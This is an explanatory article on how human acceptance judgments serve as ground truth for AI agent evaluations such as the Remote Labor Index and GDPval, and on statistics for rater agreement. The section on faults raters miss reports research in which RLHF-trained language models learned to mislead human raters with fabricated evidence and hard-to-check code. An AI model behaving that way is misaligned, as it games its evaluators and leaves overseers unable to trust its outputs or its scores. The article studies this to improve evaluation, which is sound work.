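# Human acceptance judgments as ground truth for AI agent evaluations: how reliable they are and how to report them

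## How a human's accept or reject becomes a capability score

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or operating a desktop. It works through many steps until it finishes the job or runs out of budget. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do. The evaluator gives it a fixed list of tasks, scores each result and publishes a summary figure, usually the share of tasks it got right. A benchmark is an evaluation that people run on many systems with the same tasks and scoring.

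Some results are easy to score, such as a sum with one right answer or a program that passes or fails its tests. Benchmark builders often keep to such tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its effect on the economy. Much paid work has no answer key. Suppose a client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to an existing voiceover. Thousands of different videos would do. A program can check that the file opens and lasts about a minute, but many videos that no company would pay for would also pass that check.

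*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used people to grade freelance projects for two reasons. In preliminary evaluations, rubrics, which are checklists of what the work must contain, were often insufficient, since a piece of design work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues also judged that automated graders in 2025 could not check work such as 3D models and floor plans, which requires opening the files, turning models around and comparing one file with another.

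Those people give an acceptance judgment, which is a verdict on whether a piece of work is good enough to take as it stands. A client gives one on a deliverable, and a software project's maintainer gives one when deciding whether to merge a code change. Anyone who gives such a verdict is a rater, called a "grader", "evaluator" or "annotator" in some papers. An agent's pass rate is the share of tasks on which raters accept its work.

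Ground truth is the set of answers that an evaluator treats as correct when scoring an agent. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer before anyone looks at the agent's work, but the tree-care advertisement has only the rater's verdict, so the evaluator uses that verdict as ground truth. Whether this is justified depends on the verdict's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same verdict when the same rater or a different one judges it again. Validity is how closely the verdict reflects the property it is meant to measure.

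A measurement can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Two people who weigh the same novel on a kitchen scale will get the same result, and will get it again next week, but the weight doesn't measure how good the novel is. Validity does depend on reliability, though, because verdicts that vary at random from one rater to the next can't measure anything very well.

### The Remote Labor Index

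The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work agents can do from start to finish. To source the tasks, the team hired 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, collected 550 samples of their past work, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 projects after review. Each project has a brief (the client's written order), the input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and about $633.

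The choice of projects affects what a pass can mean. The team left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and work whose quality can only be judged later, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include a good deal of design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling.

The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the grading platform can display. It cannot ask questions. When it has delivered, a rater opens the project on the platform, reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable and then examines the agent's. The platform shows the professional's work as the "reference" and the agent's as the "alternative", so the rater knows which is which. The rater then picks a point on a three-point scale and writes a justification:

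1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is of significantly lower quality, such that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and it is better overall than the reference.

Points 2 and 3 both count as a pass. Mazeika and colleagues call the resulting pass rate the automation rate.

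Under this wording, a rater has to use one rating to judge both whether the work matches the professional's and whether a client would accept it. The scale has no clear place for work that is a little worse than the reference but still good enough to use. The training materials partly address this. If the professional's own deliverable has small flaws or lacks something non-critical, raters are told not to penalise the agent for similar lapses. The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep raters, none of whom is the client who commissioned the project, from grading by personal taste.

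Raters had a soft limit of 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average. They were told to stop early and fail the work once they found a flaw that made it unusable. Three raters judged each deliverable independently, and the majority decided. The researchers then checked by hand every case in which raters had preferred the agent's work or called it equal, since there were so few. For rejections, they rechecked only a sample of 50 projects. This process can correct a pass rate downwards much more thoroughly than upwards, which is defensible when nearly everything fails, because a handful of mistaken acceptances could double the score.

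Nearly all deliverables failed in 2025, and by a wide margin. In their written justifications, raters described poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or truncated parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, with some deliverables in more than one group. One deliverable took no fine judgment to reject because it was an eight-second video and the brief asked for eight minutes.

A pass rate near zero hardly separates one agent from another, so the team added a second measure. Raters compared two agents' deliverables on the same project, and the team converted these preferences into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The best agent scored 509. The Elo scores show which agents are getting closer to the professionals, but people quote the pass rate.

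### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from occupations instead of a marketplace. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. People with at least four years of experience in each occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert made in response, such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Of the 1,320 tasks, humans graded a published subset of 220, five for each occupation.

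A second group of experts grades the deliverables. Each expert sees a request from their own occupation, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and gives detailed reasons. One comparison takes over an hour on average. The evaluators count the model's deliverable as a success if the expert ranks it above the human's or level with it. This is close to an acceptance judgment, but GDPval records only a preference, because the evaluators don't ask the experts whether they would accept the work. Treating a success as an acceptance assumes that the human's deliverable was itself good enough to accept.

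Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their blinding was imperfect. They removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert who had used these products could sometimes have guessed where a deliverable came from.

The team ran every model three times on each task, and three different experts graded each result. That makes nine comparisons per task and model, whereas the Remote Labor Index has three votes on a single deliverable. The repeated runs matter because a model's output varies from run to run, so a single attempt may be unusually good or bad.

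| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval (graded subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the rater | Does this satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, so that a reasonable client would accept it? | How do these deliverables rank? |
| Who rates | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Experienced professionals from the occupation |
| Blinding | None described; the rater knows which work is the professional's | No labels, though style can give a model away |
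| How votes combine | Majority of three raters on one deliverable | Nine comparisons per task and model, pooled into a rate |
| Use of human work | An open reference that sets the level to reach | An unlabelled competitor in the ranking |
| Time per judgment | 11.4 minutes on average | Over an hour on average |

The difference in rating time is large. Rating 240 projects with three votes of 11.4 minutes each works out to about 137 hours per agent. GDPval's 220 tasks with nine comparisons each require 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, if each comparison takes one hour and experts grade each separately. Few organisations can repeat that for every new model.

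The method of combining verdicts also affects the score, even when the same raters judge the same work. Suppose each rater accepts a deliverable with probability *p*, independently of the others. Pooling individual verdicts gives an expected pass rate of *p*. A majority of three accepts it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is the chance that all three accept (*p*³) plus the chance that exactly two do (3*p*²(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.2, the pooled rate is 20% and the majority rate is 10.4%. At *p* = 0.8, they are 80% and 89.6%. Majority voting moves the pass rate further towards the verdict most raters favour, so an agent whose work most raters would usually reject scores lower under a vote than under an average.

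The Remote Labor Index reports that its raters agreed 94.4% of the time, and GDPval reports 71% agreement. These figures can't be used to rank the protocols because they cover different tasks and different kinds of verdict.

### How the scores have moved

The best model in the 2025 GDPval paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's. The paper also states that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", but does not reconcile this with the 47.6%. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model equal to the experts would score somewhat above 50%, the figure readers tend to take as equality. If the two are equally good and a share *t* of comparisons end in a tie, the model wins (1 − *t*)/2 of them, so its wins plus ties come to (1 + *t*)/2. With 10% ties, equality is at 55%. Epoch AI, an institute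 that tracks AI progress, therefore reports the win rate and the wins-plus-ties rate separately on its page for the benchmark.

A GDPval score partly measures presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. They then gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to check its work, render its files as images and inspect the layout. With this prompt, the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate with human raters rose by five percentage points, with no change to the model. Clients do care about such defects, so the gain is real, but it reflects better presentation as much as professional skill.

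The 47.6% is a human-graded figure from October 2025, and the models behind it are several generations old. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses later scores on GDPval-AA, a separate version with its own judge. Despite the similar name, those scores do not continue the series graded by OpenAI's occupational experts. Neither do results from the experimental automated grader that OpenAI released with the benchmark, which OpenAI does not regard as a full substitute for experts.

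The Remote Labor Index has a longer series of published scores. The table lists the main ones and the number of accepted projects each percentage implies.

| Published | Agent | Pass rate | Accepted projects out of 240 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
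| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes all 240 projects count. Mazeika and colleagues describe a private set of 230 for quantitative evaluation, but no whole number out of 230 rounds to 2.5%. Six out of 240 is exactly 2.5%, and every other percentage in the table also fits a whole number out of 240.

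Fable 5's score has been reported as both 16.1% and 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the earlier figure, 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, US export controls had interrupted the run after 218 of the 240 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if the agent had failed all the missing ones. These percentages suggest that raters had accepted 35 projects at that stage. The current figure, 15.8%, is consistent with 38 acceptances across all 240 projects, which would mean the raters accepted three of the last 22.

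### Who graded the 2026 runs

People graded the July runs. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the runs, says that its partners at Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, run the manual evaluations. It mentions no change of raters or instructions. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still describes the original protocol, with the reasonable client, the three-point scale and the majority of three. This is only moderate evidence that nothing changed, because Scale Labs seems not to have revised the text when it added the new results. The page still carries the 2025 remark that automation is "near zero", a few paragraphs above a score of 15.8%.

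The agents' working conditions changed between 2025 and July 2026. In 2025, spending was capped at $30 a project, and agents on Scale's computer-use setup had one hour by default. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where the task needed one, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as critic, which reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back until it approves the work or the money runs out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects the combined progress of the models and their equipment, not of the models alone. This is reasonable to measure, since people who use agents for real work equip them too.

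The raters' job also became harder, even if their instructions stayed the same. In 2025 a rater could often fail a deliverable because the file would not open. One project in the July update asks for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and malformed. A rater who looked only at the picture could have accepted it. Fable 5's engagement ring looked far better than earlier agents' attempts, and its fault was the low-effort shape of the prongs.

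The November result is less well documented. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. The company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the 41.3% in a table of benchmark results but doesn't name the raters. For methods, the page refers readers to the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The table alone doesn't show whether Scale's raters judged this run or whether the raters used the July instructions.

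This omission matters because an automated judge can be much more lenient than human raters. When the Center for AI Safety tried one in July, it passed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at more than twice the rate that human raters did. An error of that size could turn a score of about 18% into one of about 41%, so lenient grading could explain Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%. The other scores in the table are some evidence against this. Anthropic reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1, only a little above the 15.8% that human raters gave its predecessor in July, and close to 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the same raters judged all four models, lenient grading should have raised those scores too. The jump is therefore more likely to come from Fable 5.2 itself than from the grading, but Anthropic has not said beside the table whether the raters were the same.

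Mowshowitz calls the Remote Labor Index result a large and important gain, enough on its own to establish that Fable 5.2 can handle previously impossible tasks. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The two results are compatible, because freelance projects with a complete written brief are different work from an institute's research and graphics. An employer judging its own output may also want things that a rater standing in for a reasonable client wouldn't think to ask for.

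## What an acceptance is supposed to show

Evaluators who treat acceptance judgments as ground truth may mean one of three things by "ground truth". Which one they mean determines how to interpret disagreement between raters, and it can change a result from pass to fail.

On the fact reading, an acceptance is evidence of something that is true whoever judges it, for example that the code runs or that the total is right. So when two raters disagree, at least one of them has made an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write each verdict as a true value plus an error. They divide the error into parts that come from the item (some items are hard for everybody), the rater (some lack knowledge or lean one way) and the occasion (the rater may be tired).

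On the client reading, acceptance itself counts as success. A freelancer who designs a logo is hired to satisfy the client, and no inspection of the logo could show that the client was wrong to like it. If another client would have refused the same logo, the two clients want different things and neither has made a mistake.

On the spread reading, the ground truth for a piece of work is the whole distribution of verdicts, and no single verdict is correct. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, came to this view by asking annotators which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was right. Aroyo and Welty concluded that outside mathematics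 truth is relative and closely tied to agreement. They proposed recording how many annotators chose each relation, so that an even split marks an unclear sentence. They still discounted annotators who constantly disagreed with everyone, treating them as low quality.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean only plausible differences between labels, not slips of attention. A single correct answer makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", where people largely agree, but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank also cites Alm's (2011) suggestion that acceptability may be a more useful idea than right and wrong where no real ground truth exists. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

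### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. Their work was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This persistence is one argument for the spread reading, but it proves little on its own. If 30% of readers misread a confusing sentence, about 30% will misread it whether five people read it or five hundred.

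*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a better test. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that it does, and later rejected their own reason for that answer.

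The annotators found errors of this kind in 37.6% of the items. Removing those labels reduced the average number of labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5, so the original disagreement included both mistakes and real differences of interpretation. These proportions won't apply to other tasks, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection in which earlier annotators had already disagreed. Some annotators may also have deferred to a colleague's reason because it was better worded.

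Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the main source of error depended on how they defined error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they instead counted labels that the annotator later disowned, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). With only four annotators, one unusually careless or self-critical person could account for much of the variation between annotators under this second definition.

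Benchmark builders could copy this procedure. Raters on the Remote Labor Index already write justifications, so the team could show all of them to each rater without names and ask the rater to judge each one. A rater who withdraws an acceptance after reading a colleague's note about a missing file made a mistake. If the rater still accepts the work after reading the note, the two raters probably have different standards.

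### Three hard cases

The readings agree on most very bad and very good work. They diverge on the cases below.

| | Fact reading | Client reading | Spread reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disagreement means | Somebody is wrong | Clients want different things | The work or the brief is open to interpretation |
| A correct patch in the wrong house style | Success, if the question is whether it works | Failure, if the maintainer won't merge it | The share of maintainers who would merge it |
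| A persuasive report with a hidden mistake | Failure | Success until the client finds out | Near-universal acceptance |
| A design that 60% of clients would take | No answer | Success with six clients in ten | 60% |

Patches, which are changes to existing code, seem to suit the fact reading best because an evaluator can run tests instead of relying on the maintainer's taste, though people write the tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject working code much as a fussy maintainer would. Others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI says the overly strict tests arose because developers wrote them to check one particular change,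 without considering other solutions.

The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. A test result, like a rater's verdict, is therefore evidence about whether code works, and it can be a false pass or a false failure.

The persuasive report is a problem for the client reading, because a client who would demand a refund on learning of the mistake was satisfied only because they didn't know about it. The reading is more plausible if success means that the client would still accept the work after using it, but a rater who sees the report for a few minutes can't give that verdict. The spread reading does worse, because the report would count as fully acceptable if every rater missed the wrong total and accepted it. Aroyo and Welty's exemption for mathematics helps with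 the total, but not with a misquoted contract or an invented source.

The design is the opposite case. An evaluator who treats acceptance as a judgment of fact would have to say that 40% of clients are mistaken about what they want.

Many commissions are judged in several ways at once. A market report, for example, has figures that are right or wrong, a format the client requested and a tone readers will like or dislike. A single accept or reject verdict merges the three, which is a reason to collect separate verdicts when the parts matter separately, as when a customer-service agent completes a task by breaking company policy.

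### Why majority voting is not neutral

When three raters decide by majority vote, work that a share *p* of raters would accept passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That probability is 2.8% if 10% of raters would accept the work, 21.6% if 30% would, and 64.8% if 60% would. A single rater would pass the work with probability *p*, so the majority vote changes the pass rate by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The largest changes are a drop of nearly ten percentage points when *p* is about 21% and an equal rise when *p* is about 79%.

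If an acceptance is meant to show a fact about the item, majority voting makes it more reliable, provided that most raters are right about that item. If 30% of raters would miss a fault, a three-rater panel misses it only 21.6% of the time. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) found that majority voting does very well when each item has at least five labels and most of the workers are good. More elaborate statistical models could still beat it with three labels or fewer, and the Remote Labor Index uses three. When most raters would miss a fault, majority voting makes a miss more likely. If 60% would miss it, a three-rater panel misses it 64.8% of the time, and a larger panel misses it more often.

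The same arithmetic distorts the score under the client reading. An agent might complete 100 projects, each of which 30% of clients would take. If each project goes to one randomly chosen client, about 30 sell, but panels of three would pass only about 22. A second agent might produce 30 projects that every client wants and 70 that no client wants. It also sells 30, and the panels pass all 30. The two agents satisfy equally many clients, but the second scores about eight points higher because its support is concentrated in fewer projects.

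The "reasonable client" wording partly justifies the vote. The question of what a reasonable client would do may have one right answer, which each of the three raters is trying to give. If so, the pass rate estimates the share of projects that most reasonable clients would accept. Readers who want to know about sales need a different figure, the share of clients whom the agent would satisfy.

If the spread of raters' judgments is itself the result, majority voting discards it, because a 2–1 split and a unanimous panel both become "accepted". Publishing the individual votes would show how often raters split across a whole benchmark, but three votes give little information about any one deliverable. A deliverable that 60% of raters would accept gets three acceptances about 22% of the time and three rejections about 6% of the time. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the distribution of answers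 stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence.

### From acceptance to capability

People quote a pass rate as evidence of what an agent can do. That inference needs three premises:

1. The raters can detect the faults that matter.
2. They apply the standard that the evaluator intended.
3. They judge as the real recipient of the work would.

If all the premises hold, the acceptance rate equals the share of tasks on which the agent's work would have served its recipient. On the fact reading, the premise about recipients is unnecessary, because working code works for anyone. On the client reading, the inference depends mainly on that premise, unless the actual client does the rating.

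Evaluators usually train raters to apply the intended standard. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions and audited their raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. This makes raters apply the same standard, but it may still not be the one the evaluator wanted. Aroyo and Welty argue that increasingly detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they push people into answers they don't believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from" the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

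The premise about recipients is hard to test because the recipient is usually absent from the evaluation. The Remote Labor Index uses trained raters in place of clients. GDPval's experts are good judges of craft because they share an occupation with the person who did the work, but the recipient of a lawyer's memo is often not a lawyer. Professionals and lay people can notice different things. When Aroyo and Welty showed medical experts a sentence that merely mentioned haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, the experts marked a causal relation because they knew that one exists. Lay annotators relied on the sentence alone and marked none. Aroyo and Welty also cite a video archive where professional cataloguers' vocabulary contained only 14% of the tags that lay users searched for.

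### Faults that raters miss

Faults were easy to detect in 2025, when many deliverables were corrupt or incomplete. The Remote Labor Index team rechecked 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections, so the rate of such errors is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. Checking the acceptances works only if a researcher sees faults that the raters missed, so a deliverable with a fault that neither can see still counts as accepted. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and allowing more time.

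*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence that raters can miss more faults as models change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. The training therefore rewards whatever raters approve of, including some outputs that are wrong.

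Wen and colleagues tested models before and after this training on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run their own tests. The 35 raters for the reading task came from Upwork, and the 10 for the programming task were students experienced in Python. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

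| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained models' errors had become harder to catch because the models invented more plausible evidence, kept their arguments consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual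 correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The programming raters' verdicts also correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). This suggests that raters shared some errors, which limits how much a majority vote can help. Even if raters judged independently, and all wrong answers in the first row of the table were equally convincing, a majority vote of three raters would reduce the share of wrong answers accepted before training, from 41.0% to 36.6%, but increase it after training, from 65.1% to 72.0%.

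These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the raters worked under tight limits. The programming result is also less surprising than the others, because the researchers modelled the training signal on their raters' habit of writing a few simple tests. The row for general chatbot preferences is more relevant, since developers commonly use such data. Benchmark raters have some advantages over Wen's. GDPval's experts take over an hour, and raters on the Remote Labor Index see a professional's version of the same work, but 11.4 minutes is a short time to examine a project that took a professional a day or more.

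The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index's July 2026 setup adds a related risk. Its repeated reviews probably remove many real faults, but they also favour work whose faults a reviewer can't see. If the human raters overlook the same things as the critic, some of the increase in pass rate will come from work that looks better without being better. To find out how much, people with the source files and no deadline would have to inspect the accepted work more slowly.

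### When the agent is right and the rater is wrong

An agent can also be right where the people who grade it are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and compared agents' numerical answers with the physicists' own. GPT-6 Astra was at first marked wrong on several problems that it had solved. When the researchers went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

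*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited six benchmarks. On the three built from public exercises and examinations, they examined 152 cases that graders had marked wrong and found the model at fault in only four. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference solutions or graders that failed to recognise a correct answer.

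After the auditors corrected the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but they had also cut the set from 202 questions to 116. The scores work out to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the rise comes from removing questions, mostly ones the model had failed. CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems, gives stronger evidence because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The same model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

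Both studies concern answer keys, and many of the graders that Ansari and colleagues audited were programs, so neither study measures how often a live rater rejects good work. They do show that experts can be wrong in their own field about questions with definite answers, and that a capable agent's "failures" are a good place to look for experts' mistakes. Physicists could check a disputed answer by redoing the calculation. For peer reviewers, a paper's later citations provide a weaker check. A rater who rejects an unfamiliar but sound building layout may have no check at all, and the rater's mistake will be scored as the agent's.

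## How much raters agree, and how to read the figure

Evaluators usually check whether acceptance judgments are reliable by having a second rater judge the same work and counting how often the two agree. High agreement isn't evidence of validity, since both raters can overlook the same fault. It may not be good evidence of reliability either, because two raters who reject almost everything will almost always agree, even if neither examines the work.

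### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose raters A and B judge the same 100 deliverables (the numbers are invented):

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A rejects | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They both accept 25 and both reject 55, so their raw agreement is 80%.

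Some of that agreement would occur even if the verdicts had nothing to do with the work. If A accepted a random 40% of deliverables and B a random 30%, both would accept 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% and both would reject 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. They would agree 54% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

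A and B's agreement is 57% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement statistics, points out that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

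### Why kappa falls when nearly all verdicts are alike

Now suppose A and B accept only 12 deliverables each, with only two in common. They still agree on 80 of the 100, because they both accept two and both reject 78. But raters who each accepted a random 12% would agree 78.9% of the time, so kappa drops to 0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

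Kappa is often low in practice even when raters agree on almost everything. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scored AI models for geographic data on how easy they are to use. On one attribute, the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. The formula gives this result when one rater scores all 14 models the same and the other differs on just one, because observed and chance agreement are then both 13/14. On another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models, and the paper again reports 0.00. If all the scores were identical, chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero, so kappa would be undefined.

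*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a more extreme case. Two annotators scoring the form of summaries gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. Fourteen summaries could produce these numbers. If one annotator marks down two summaries, the other marks down a different one, and all the other scores are the same, agreement is 11/14, chance agreement is 80.6%, and kappa is −0.11.

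A little algebra shows what is going on. Let *p* be the share of raters who would accept a particular deliverable, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all deliverables. Two randomly chosen raters disagree about a deliverable with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this over the deliverables and putting it into the kappa formula gives

kappa = (variance of *p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

The numerator is the variance in acceptability across deliverables, and the denominator is the largest value that variance could have at this acceptance rate. If every deliverable has the same 5% chance of acceptance, raters agree 90.5% of the time and kappa is 0. If all raters accept the same 5% of deliverables and reject the rest, kappa is 1. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are careless or that the deliverables differ little in acceptability.

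Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes both sides. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term uses every rating, as though raters had made all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the subjects are very similar. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for accept-or-reject verdicts is 2*m*(1 − *m*). In the example with 12 acceptances each, AC1 is 0.75 and kappa is 0.05.

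*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared kappa-like statistics on a million two-by-two tables and favoured AC1 over kappa. But its benchmark was G, which for two categories is raw agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so statistics that stay close to raw agreement were bound to do well. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage in small studies. It also cites a warning from Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated and doesn't repair the original estimate.

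The warning matters for acceptance judgments because two raters who each accept 2.5% of deliverables at random get an AC1 of 0.95. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often raters agree, but a high value doesn't show that they can pick out the acceptable work. Kappa is more useful for judging whether they can, as long as the reader also knows the acceptance rate.

### More raters and finer scales

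Cohen's kappa covers two raters who put the same items into categories. James describes several statistics for other designs:

| Statistic | Use | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters | Counts the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, so a 2–1 split scores one-third |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores from two raters | Gives partial credit for near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered scores or numbers, from any number of raters, with gaps allowed | Compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance |
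| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Lopsided verdicts; AC2 is for ordered scores | Replaces kappa's chance term |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores | Estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items |

Alpha for two raters is not exactly the same as Cohen's kappa, although James equates them. Cohen's kappa keeps the two raters' acceptance rates separate, while alpha and Fleiss' kappa pool them. In the first example, pooling 40% and 30% into 35% gives an alpha of 0.56, compared with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. The gap grows when one rater is much stricter than the other.

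Agreement statistics that give partial credit for near misses depend on how much credit they give. *PrivDev* (2026), a software privacy project, divides the gap between two scores by the length of the scale, squares the result, and subtracts it from 1. Two raters who are half the scale apart therefore get a credit of 0.75. They would get 0.5 if the gap were not squared.

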